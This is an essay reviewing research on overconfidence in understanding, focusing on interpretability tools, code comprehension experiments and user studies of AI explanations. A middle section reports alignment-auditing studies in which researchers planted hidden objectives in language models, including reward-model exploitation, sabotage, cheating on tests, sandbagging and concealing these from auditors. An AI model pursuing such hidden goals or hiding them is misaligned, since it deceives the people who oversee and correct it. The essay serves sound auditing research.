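The feeling of understanding may come early because people answer an easier question than the one they face. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. People who know what a device does can mistake this for knowing its mechanism. A researcher may know that a feature responds to Texas, and that strengthening it makes a model write about Texas, without knowing how the model computes the feature.

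### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured this kind of overconfidence in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again along the way. According to Ylikoski, the ratings fell sharply across several studies, and participants were often shocked by how little they knew.

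People often think they understand something better than they do. This illusion of explanatory depth is strongest for causal mechanisms. People judge much more accurately how well they know facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes, and most of them apply to interpretability tools. People mistake what they can work out while looking at an object for what they remember, and a researcher usually has the attribution graph on the screen. They also mistake understanding one level of a system for understanding the levels below it. Knowing that the brakes stop a car feels like knowing how brakes work, and a box labelled "say a capital" could have the same effect. Explanations of mechanisms also have no obvious end, unlike naming the capital of France, because someone explaining a zip or a circuit could nearly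 always go further.

Trying to explain one thing can also lower people's ratings of how well they understand other things, as Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. The usual account of the experiment, that people who try to explain a zip discover the gaps in their knowledge of zips, therefore doesn't fully explain the result. In their first experiment, 240 people rated six devices, explained one of them, and rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the devices they had not explained. Because people tend to give higher ratings the first time they use a scale, two further experiments, with 327 and 264 people, added a comparison group that explained nothing. Explaining one thing still lowered people's ratings of others. For example, people who had tried to explain a zip reported knowing less about how snow forms.

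A researcher who feels less sure after trying to explain a circuit may have lost some confidence in general. The feeling doesn't identify which part of the circuit they have misunderstood, but they can look for missing steps in their written explanation.

### Programmers' judgements of their own work

Programmers' sense of how well they understand code can change without any change in their actual understanding. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), Wyrich and colleagues showed two groups the same code with an invented comprehensibility score. One group's score suggested that the code was easy to understand, and the other's suggested that it was hard. The scores had a large effect on how participants rated the code, but no detectable effect on how quickly or correctly they answered questions about it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure to pull later estimates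 towards it.

Even a hint without a number can change how people rate code. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) reports an experiment with 206 students and 50 professionals, some of whom read in the task description that the code would be easy or hard. Those told it would be hard rated it as harder than the others did, and the hint affected professionals as much as students. The paper recommends that researchers replace such ratings with objective measures wherever they can.

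Feature pages can create the same problem if they display an automatic score beside each label. A user who sees 0.95 may feel that they understand the feature better than a user who sees 0.60, regardless of how much either has learned about it. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a researcher could test it by showing people the same feature with different scores.

Scalabrino and colleagues had 63 developers read short Java methods, say whether they had understood them, and then answer three questions about each. They counted a method as deceptive if a developer claimed to understand it but got fewer than half the questions right. They also tested 121 metrics of the code and its documentation, and none predicted understandability well. A programmer who wants to know whether a feeling of understanding is justified therefore can't rely on a metric and has to answer questions about the code.

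A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, is often cited as evidence of how badly programmers judge themselves. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, although the interval around this estimate was 2% to 39%.

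The slowdown probably doesn't apply to current tools. In February 2026 METR reported results from a second study with newer ones. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought these figures understated the benefit, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The first trial is still relevant here because developers misjudged whether a tool had helped or hindered them on work they had just finished. But METR asked them about speed, so the trial is only indirect evidence about how well people judge their understanding.

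### Confidence in explanations of AI systems

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to explanations of a machine-learning model. The model, a random forest, combined the votes of many decision trees to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment. Forty people took part supervised on video calls, and 107 did so online without supervision. Most reported no practical knowledge of AI.

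Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests whose cells were coloured by their effect on the prediction. The effects came from SHAP, a widely used attribution method that divides each prediction among the inputs:

predicted risk = 32% + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₇.

Here 32% is the average risk, and each φ is the contribution of one of the seven inputs. In one request, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. The average and the contributions always add up exactly to the predicted risk, which makes each prediction look simple. But the same input can have a different effect on another request, because the model combines inputs in complicated ways.

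Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the inputs.

| Stage just completed | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
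| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the test questions asked which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall into. The other two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Someone who guessed would get 6/5 + 2/3 ≈ 1.9 of the eight questions right on average. The supervised group got 2.85 right and the unsupervised group 2.66, so both groups had learned a little.

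Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, which spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with about seven in the unsupervised group. Making predictions didn't significantly lower ratings in either group. In the unsupervised group, ratings fell significantly only when participants saw how many answers they had got wrong, and the average was then lower than before they saw any explanations.

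Chromik and colleagues did not test participants before showing them the explanations, so the results can't show how much the explanations helped. Some participants may also have become too pessimistic after a poor score. Still, the ratings participants gave before and after seeing their scores can't both have been accurate, and many evaluations of explanations collect only the first kind.

Data scientists are closer to interpretability researchers than these participants were. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Each used either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to plot the effect of every input separately. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10%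 of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This produced a spike at 38 in the plot.

Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

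Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw manipulated displays, in which the names of the inputs were rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These participants were less confident than the other participants that the model was reasonable, but they were about as confident in the explanations and as willing to deploy the model. Only 2% to 6% of the people surveyed, depending on the type of display, could accurately describe what its score axis measured.

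People in this survey who felt that they understood the displays did better on four questions about reading them, with a correlation of 0.49. But those questions tested whether people could tell what a display showed, not whether they understood how the model worked. A participant could read a manipulated display perfectly, and be right to feel confident about that reading, but still come away with a false account of the model.

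*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people notice what an AI system can't do. Several systems answered questions about images. For half the items, the researchers secretly gave the systems black-and-white versions, while participants always saw the images in colour. The researchers chose items that the systems answered correctly in colour and wrongly in black and white. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the systems' written explanations. For example, one system that was given a summer picture in black and white answered that it showed autumn, and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry.

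On the black-and-white items, participants without explanations rated the systems' ability to recognise colours at about 1.7 out of 5, while those with explanations rated it at about 2.2. Ratings of every other ability and of overall competence were also higher with explanations. Some of these increases could have been justified, since an explanation might reveal that a system had recognised shapes correctly, but the higher colour rating was a mistake. The mistake was fairly small, because participants in both groups could see that the answers were wrong and rated the systems poorly. Explanations may well be more misleading when users can't easily check the answers.

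### What expertise changes

Few of these participants specialised in the tools they were using. Interpretability researchers often know the mathematics behind a tool, and some of them built it, so they should make fewer of the mistakes that Kaur and colleagues observed, such as misreading an axis.

The survey gives this some support. People with more experience of machine learning read the displays more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable, but these correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounted for about 3% and 7% of the variation. But one person with two months' experience was worried by the spike in the age plot, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in a manipulated display.

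Other evidence suggests that expertise doesn't remove the problem. Psychologists have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. The professional programmers were as susceptible to anchoring as the students, and METR's developers misjudged AI's effect on projects they had worked on for years.

Ylikoski gives reasons why scientists may find it harder to judge understanding than Rozenblit and Keil's participants did. Scientists have no expert's explanation to compare with their own, and they often have to judge the understanding of colleagues in other specialities. They also work hard to learn their theories and instruments, and can mistake knowing these for understanding the phenomenon. A researcher may know exactly how a transcoder is trained and what every edge in an attribution graph means, yet still misunderstand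 how the model produces its answer. Experts could be more prone to this mistake than novices, who know that they don't understand the graph.

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists usually understand less than they believe, and that a model that predicts well makes this overconfidence worse. Their example is a question about dice that Isaac Newton received in the 1690s. Newton correctly calculated which of three outcomes was most probable, but the reason he gave in words was wrong and would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem.

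In a reply, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) objects to treating every incomplete explanation as an illusion, because scientists who regard their explanations as provisional know that something is missing. The objection is fair, and interpretability papers often list their limitations. But an author can admit in general that an explanation is incomplete and still be overconfident about a particular step. Heck's reply and the paper it answers are both essays, and neither measures how often scientists have the illusion.

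Interpretability researchers plausibly overestimate their understanding, but nobody knows by how much. Researchers could find out with a version of Chromik's procedure. Participants would study a published circuit, rate their understanding of it, explain it without the diagram, predict the results of some unpublished interventions, and then see the results. Including both the circuit's discoverers and other specialists would show whether people judge their own circuits more generously.

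### Checking one's own understanding

A researcher can start by closing the display and explaining the mechanism from memory. For the Dallas prompt, this means drawing the features, the arrows between them and the evidence for each arrow, then comparing the drawing with the graph. Anything missing is something the researcher was reading off the screen. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) recommends designing tools that help users construct their own explanations, partly because an explanation from the system can persuade people without improving their understanding.

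Vague wording can hide a gap in understanding even in a written explanation. "The model integrates the information about the state" sounds like a step but describes no mechanism. Ylikoski suggests making the question more precise by adding a contrast. Explaining why the model said "Austin" and not "Sacramento" requires citing the Texas features, while explaining why it said "Austin" and not "Texas" requires citing the features for saying a capital. A researcher who gives the same answer to both questions has probably not separated the two parts of the mechanism.

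Another check is to predict a result before looking at it. The researcher writes down each prediction with a probability, then compares the average probability with the proportion that turn out to be correct:

overconfidence = average stated probability − proportion correct.

Suppose a researcher makes 20 independent predictions, each with 85% confidence, and gets 13 (65%) right. The overconfidence is 20 percentage points. If the researcher's predictions were right 85% of the time, a score of 13 or lower would happen only about 2% of the time, so the researcher is probably overconfident. With 15 right, bad luck would be a reasonable explanation, since a score that low would happen about 17% of the time.

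Chromik's results suggest that comparing a prediction with the outcome matters more than making the prediction. The participants stayed confident while they answered the test questions and became less confident only when they saw the results. Researchers also need to write their predictions down, because people easily believe they expected a result once they have seen it.

Newton's mistake shows why correct predictions on familiar cases aren't enough. A researcher should also predict the effects of changes inside the model, including ones nobody has tried. Most people who have read about the Dallas prompt could predict that replacing the Texas features with California ones will produce "Sacramento". It is harder to predict how far someone can weaken the Texas features before the model stops outputting "Austin", because the graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researcher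 has to know how the two paths combine, which is easy to overlook in the diagram. A researcher who has no idea what the answer will be has found a gap in their understanding before running the experiment.

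## Measuring whether a tool helps its user

A researcher who correctly predicts the effect of an intervention understands something about the model, but they might have made the same prediction without the tool, from the prompt and the output alone. Testing whether a tool helps requires comparing how well people with and without it answer questions whose answers are already known. Programming researchers have run such comparisons since the 1970s, and we can learn as much from the flaws in their experiments as from the results.

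### Lessons from forty years of programming experiments

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) examined 95 studies published between 1979 and 2019. Most did not clearly define what they were measuring. The median study had 34 participants. The participants were all students in 51 studies and all professionals in only nine.

The code was usually short. One study used programs of 3 to 24 lines, and another described 50 to 100 lines as ideal. Only three of the 95 studies used proprietary code from industry. This is partly because Wyrich and colleagues included only experiments on bottom-up comprehension, which probably excluded much of the research on large systems. Short code also suits some questions, such as whether variable names matter. But a result from 20 lines may not hold for a system that nobody can read in full.

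The studies are hard to combine because no two had the same design. Participants answered questions about the code in 33 of them, worked out its output in 26, and summarised it in 22. These choices matter because, as Feitelson (2021) explains in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, participants can work out a program's output by executing it line by line in their heads, without learning what the program is for. They can also fix some crashes without knowing what the function does. A question about output tests more if the code disappears from the screen before participants see the question.

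Sometimes participants can guess the answer. One test of memory for names offered the choices "fill pathname", "full mathname", "full pathname" and "full pathnum", only one of which makes sense. Hints can be less obvious. In the experiment where descriptive names helped Java developers find an error about 14% faster, the program called the wrong helper function out of two. Feitelson points out that the program didn't need the function it called and never called the other one. Someone who noticed this could have found the error without following the rest of the code.

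Feitelson also objects to Soloway and Ehrlich's program in which a variable called Max held the smallest number. The only clue to the program's real purpose was the variable's starting value, which was easy to overlook, and the variable's name contradicted that clue. Participants who got this program wrong may have trusted the misleading name, and such mistakes are weak evidence of how they cope with unconventional code in general.

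Speed and accuracy can also measure different things. In one experiment, loops that counted down took people slightly longer to understand, while loops with unusual starting or stopping points caused more errors. Feitelson and colleagues interpreted time as a sign of difficulty and errors as a sign of surprise. A tool could therefore make people faster but leave them just as likely to miss something unexpected, and a score that combined speed and accuracy would hide this.

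Differences between participants can be larger than the effect of a tool. Of the 25 studies that gave each condition to different people, only six balanced the groups by experience or skill. Replacing students with professionals may not solve this, since a final-year student may be much like a new professional. Feitelson prefers to test skill directly, and notes that experienced professionals are effectively novices with a new technology. By this reasoning, an engineer with ten years in machine learning who has never used an SAE is effectively a novice with SAEs.

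Tests of interpretability tools have similar shortcuts. Someone who knows the capital of California can predict that a model will answer "Sacramento" when "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" in the prompt, without understanding anything about the model. If they have the diagram, they can also name the features between "Dallas" and "Austin" by reading the labels.

### Early tests of explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test of simulatability that avoids both shortcuts. Participants predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations of other examples, and the measure was

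effect = accuracy after explanations − accuracy before.

The researchers included equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong, so knowing the right answer did not help. They also hid the explanations during the test. In a second kind of test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted what the model would do with an altered version of the input.

Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,000 responses to test five explanation methods on text and tabular data, and found clear benefits in only two cases. LIME, the method behind the husky and wolf maps, helped people predict outputs for tabular data. A method that compared each input with similar examples helped people predict outputs for altered inputs. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

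People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone received the same predictions, but participants saw either two or eight inputs, with the model's weight for each either shown or hidden.

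People who could see the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because the extra figures overloaded them. This happened even though the weights were a perfectly faithful explanation. The participants were not specialists. An interpretability researcher might cope better with a few extra numbers, but an attribution graph contains far more.

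*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested how well tools help find faults by planting faults in a network. The researchers trained an image classifier to respond wrongly to 12 hidden triggers, such as a particular patch in an image. They tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, and the methods often failed to identify it. They also tested whether images generated from the network by seven other methods helped people recognise the triggers. When researchers plant a fault, they know what a tool should find, which they seldom know when they study an ordinary model. However, a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself.

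### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted something more complicated in a language model, then gave the model to researchers who did not know what had been planted. They first trained the model on documents about invented flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. Finally, they trained it to conceal this objective.

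Four teams searched the model for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find it. The successful teams' techniques included SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model misbehave.

An SAE can help a team decide what to search for in the training data. If a feature is active while the model writes a recipe, and its top-activating examples are about flaws in reward models, the team can search for documents about those flaws. A team can also find the same documents without an SAE, by noticing too much chocolate in the recipes and searching the data for "chocolate". The successful teams could use either method, so their success doesn't show that they needed the SAE.

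Even the effect of access to the weights and training data is uncertain. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team without access, so the result could easily be luck. The teams also differed in skill, and each team had either both the weights and the training data or neither, so their effects can't be separated. The game also didn't include two comparable teams, one with SAEs and one without.

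Researchers would need many such pairs to measure how much SAEs contribute. Raising a team's chance of success from 50% to 75% would be a large effect, but an experiment would still need about 58 teams with SAEs and 58 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results nearly impossible. The same people also can't play twice, because they know the answer after the first game.

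The exercise is good evidence that skilled researchers with enough access can uncover a model's hidden objective. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. Prompting alone was not enough to identify these models, which also suggests that access matters. Neither game shows which tool a researcher should use first.

### Repeating the game with AI agents

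Anthropic's solution was to give the game to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Like the developers at the software start-up, it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning.

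The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on a new model. The agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not. Anthropic therefore warns against drawing confident conclusions about which tools would help human auditors.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in each of many copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool,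 or 896 times per tool.

The agent could always chat with the model. Some of the extra tools generated many prompts automatically and returned the model's responses:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
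| Reading transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the tool had this model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model. No tool that looked inside the model helped with this behaviour.

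SAEs helped little overall on any type of model, though they were useful in particular cases. When a model was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts without an SAE and 8 of 16 with one, because the SAE displayed features related to regulation. With two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts each on the same model. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only on the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Like many students who had the ranked list of suspicious lines, the agent failed to recognise relevant evidence that the tool had shown it.

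Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often neglected a useful tool or followed its false leads. In two thirds of attempts, agents never used a tool that had the model continue raw text from prompts they had to write themselves. Steering a model towards honesty often produced confessions to faults it did not have, and agents wasted time on these. A tool can therefore do well in a test of its output and still make its user less successful.

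Interpretability tools were key in Anthropic's game but made little difference here, possibly in part because of how Marks and colleagues planted the objective. Among the *AuditBench* models with the weaker training against confession, tools that looked inside the model raised the agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. The model in Anthropic's game had also learned from documents. Earlier work found that such training can leave traces that simple interpretability methods can read, so the game may have favoured these tools. With the stronger training against confession, the tools made the agents slightly less successful on average.

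The SAE results also depend on the particular tool. It gave the agent a filtered list of features from 50 general prompts and did not let the agent explore features freely as a person might. A more capable agent or an experienced researcher might have made better use of the list.

The scoring in *AuditBench* has another weakness. The agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, so wrong guesses didn't count against it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models in its test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. But the saboteurs had not learned to hide their behaviour, and the result doesn't measure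 how much the agent helped, because nobody attempted the same audit without it.

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes judging progress in auditing by how much new tools improve agents' scores on standard tests. Richard Ngo objected in a comment on the post that great science often introduces new concepts that researchers can't compare numerically with the old ones. This is a good reason not to judge all interpretability research by such scores. The objection matters less when someone claims that a tool helps auditors, because that claim implies that audits will improve. The greater problem is that people may not benefit from a tool as agents do.

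### How often researchers test tools on people

Few researchers check whether their tools help users. Of the explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, 77% proposed a new method and 56% reported a test of faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The apartment experiment shows why a test of faithfulness is not enough to establish that a tool helps its user.

The 11% figure is approximate because it comes from a language model that answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22. If the model was wrong about user studies 12% of the time, false positives alone could account for nearly all of the 11%. But its error rate on this question was probably lower, because user studies are easier to recognise than most of what the other questions covered. At two other conferences in 2025, one on computer vision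 and one on language, the figure was 19 to 20%. The count excluded conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

The accompanying survey had 43 respondents. Nine had worked only with models simple enough to interpret directly, so most of the reported percentages cover the other 34. To check whether their explanations were correct, 15 of the 34 compared them with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative measure, and four ran a user study. The comparison with expert knowledge can be misleading, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should disagree with the experts. An expert on wolves would reject "snow" as a reason to call an animal a wolf, even though the classifier did rely on it.

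User studies are slow and expensive, and Moshkovitz and colleagues don't expect one for every new method. They recommend checking whether an automatic measure predicts how well people do on a particular task before using it for that task. This check is needed because a higher score may not mean that people do better. The feature labels that researchers wrote for Parkhamchuk and Payne scored lower than automatic ones, but only a test with readers could show which were more useful.

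### An experiment on circuit diagrams

None of these studies tested whether a circuit diagram helps people understand a model. A sound test would need a network whose mechanism the experimenters know for certain, and the easiest way to get one is to build it.

Suppose they build a network that takes three numbers and outputs the middle one by calculating

middle = total − largest − smallest.

Many networks are made of units that output max(0, x). The larger of two numbers a and b equals a + max(0, b − a), and a similar formula gives the smaller, so the experimenters can set the weights so that the network does this calculation exactly. Component 1 holds the total, component 2 the largest number and component 3 the smallest. The output is component 1 minus the other two, so the inputs 2, 5 and 9 give 16 − 9 − 2 = 5.

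One group of participants would get a diagram of this mechanism. Another would get a false diagram with the same number of boxes and arrows, which would describe component 1 as a store for the three numbers and components 2 and 3 as switches that exclude the largest and smallest. The false mechanism would also output the middle number, so nobody could reject the diagram by looking at ordinary inputs and outputs. The last group would get no diagram. Everyone could see the values of the components and try a few interventions of their own.

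In the test, participants would mainly predict the effects of interventions they had not tried, such as what happens to the output for 2, 5 and 9 if someone doubles component 2.

| Group | Prediction from what they have | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| True diagram | 16 − 18 − 2 = −4 | −4 |
| False diagram | 5, since the switch is already on | −4 |
| No diagram | Depends on what they have worked out | −4 |

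A careful participant with the false diagram could notice the error, because component 1 has the value 16, which is a strange way to store 2, 5 and 9. Real diagrams can also contain mistakes, so the experiment should measure how often people find them. This network is probably too easy for specialists, so the experimenters would need several networks of varying difficulty and a pilot study to choose between them.

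Participants would answer half the questions with the diagram on the screen and half without it, to separate what they understood from what they can read off. A few questions should have no answer in the diagram, with "I can't tell from this" as an option. The experimenters could time answers with a method that Feitelson describes. Participants press a button when they think they know the answer, which stops the clock and freezes the display, and only then type it in. Times for wrong answers should be analyzed separately, because a short time can mean that the participant gave up.

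Participants would also state how likely each answer is to be right. One way to score these probabilities is

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81, and one given with 60% confidence costs 0.36. If both diagrams raised confidence by the same amount but only the true one raised accuracy, participants' confidence would be no guide to whether their diagram was right.

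The group without a diagram makes it possible to measure both the benefit and the harm:

B = accuracy with true diagram − accuracy with none

H = accuracy with none − accuracy with false diagram.

If a proportion r of diagrams are false and users can't tell which, diagrams improve average accuracy only when (1 − r)B > rH, or r < B/(B + H), where B is the accuracy gained from a true diagram and H is the accuracy lost with a false one. If people scored 60% with no diagram, 80% with a true one and 30% with a false one, diagrams would help on average only if fewer than 40% of them were false. Without the false-diagram group, the experimenters would know the benefit of a good diagram but not how reliable diagrams have to be.

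To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two of its three groups, the experiment would need about 64 people in each group, or 192 altogether. There may not be that many willing specialists. If each person instead worked on three networks, one in each condition, about 34 people could be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a person's scores. The experimenters would randomise the order and the pairing of networks with conditions, and wouldn't tell participants their results until the end. Someone who caught a false diagram might still distrust the next one, so the experimenters should also analyse the results for each person's first network separately. Participants should know from the start that a diagram may contain errors. A short skills test beforehand would let the experimenters check whether the diagrams help specialists and newcomers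 differently.

Success on hand-built networks would not prove that diagrams help with trained ones, which are much less tidy. A follow-up could use an attribution graph from a language model and swap the labels of two groups of features in the false version. Nobody would know the model's full mechanism, but the experimenters could run interventions in advance and use the results as the correct answers. They would need to include prompts that the model gets wrong, so that participants could not succeed just by knowing the capitals of US states.

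By one estimate, the model for the game with four teams took 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, though a similar one would now take perhaps 1.5 to 3 months. A network that finds the middle of three numbers might take an afternoon to build. The first experiment would mostly require specialists' time, perhaps two hours each.

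## When an AI system writes the explanation

Language models can now name variables, label features, run interventions on a network and write up the results. The person who would once have done this work now reads the write-up and decides whether to believe it. Most of the evidence on how well people make this judgment comes from studies of programmers and reverse engineers.

### Reverse engineers with a language model

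*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) recorded 48 reverse engineers for 109 hours. Half called themselves experts and half novices. Each analysed two compiled programs of roughly 450 lines, without being able to run them, and explained in writing how an attacker could read a secret file. One program was a server that took commands over a network, and the other was an encrypted file manager. For one program, chosen at random, participants had a language model inside the decompiler that could summarise a function, recognise a standard algorithm, suggest names, look for security flaws and answer questions.

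Two researchers scored each write-up from 0 to 8, and the main measure was

understanding rate = score / minutes spent.

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it, a 98% increase before rounding. With the model, their rate no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate, which hardly changed. The novices' gain may be much smaller, because the paper elsewhere gives their unaided rate as 0.06. The rate also rises when someone learns the same amount in less time, so novices did not necessarily understand twice as much.

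The model did change how experts spent their time. They got through four functions that implemented standard algorithms much faster, but spent much longer on two functions specific to the program. A language model has probably seen many versions of a standard algorithm in its training data, but nothing quite like a program's own request handler.

Participants renamed functions and variables, wrote comments and worked out data types. Those who did more of this themselves scored higher (p = 0.01). The number of names, comments and types that the model wrote showed no such relationship with scores (p = 0.34). With the model, the average total of all three rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices.

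Inaccurate names don't fully explain this. For standard algorithms, 85% of the model's function names were right, compared with 66% of people's. For other functions, the figures were 57% and 65%, which is not a significant difference. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to a hypothesis about what the code does, and that accepting a ready-made name skips this step. That would also fit the decompiler study in which DIRTY's names didn't help readers on average. But people find it easier to name a function once they understand it, so understanding may have produced the names. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to write names and others to accept them.

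Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow (a flaw that lets data spill into neighbouring memory) in the server program. Each had asked the model to look for flaws, and each time it suggested an overflow in a different function. They spent more than three times as long as average on these functions and still believed the overflow was real. Ten write-ups with the model and ten without it each contained at least one mistake, so mistakes in general were no more common with it, but only people who had used the model described something that wasn't in the code.

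The sessions took place in 2024 and 2025, with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models should choose better names and invent fewer flaws, so those figures are out of date. But if naming things themselves helps people understand a program, better names from a model won't replace that benefit. One of the experts worried that novices would "reverse a lot of programs without actually understanding what's going on".

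### Learning from code that a model wrote

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested a similar worry with a randomised experiment. It gave 52 people, most of them working developers, two tasks that used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could consult a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

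The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01) and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
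|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the people who asked for explanations may have been more interested or more able to begin with. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same point and describes experiments with conflicting results. In one, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among those who had used it to explain concepts. In trials with a total of 1,222 people, assistance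 lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The effect of an assistant therefore seems to depend heavily on what people ask it for, but confirming this would require assigning the different kinds of use at random.

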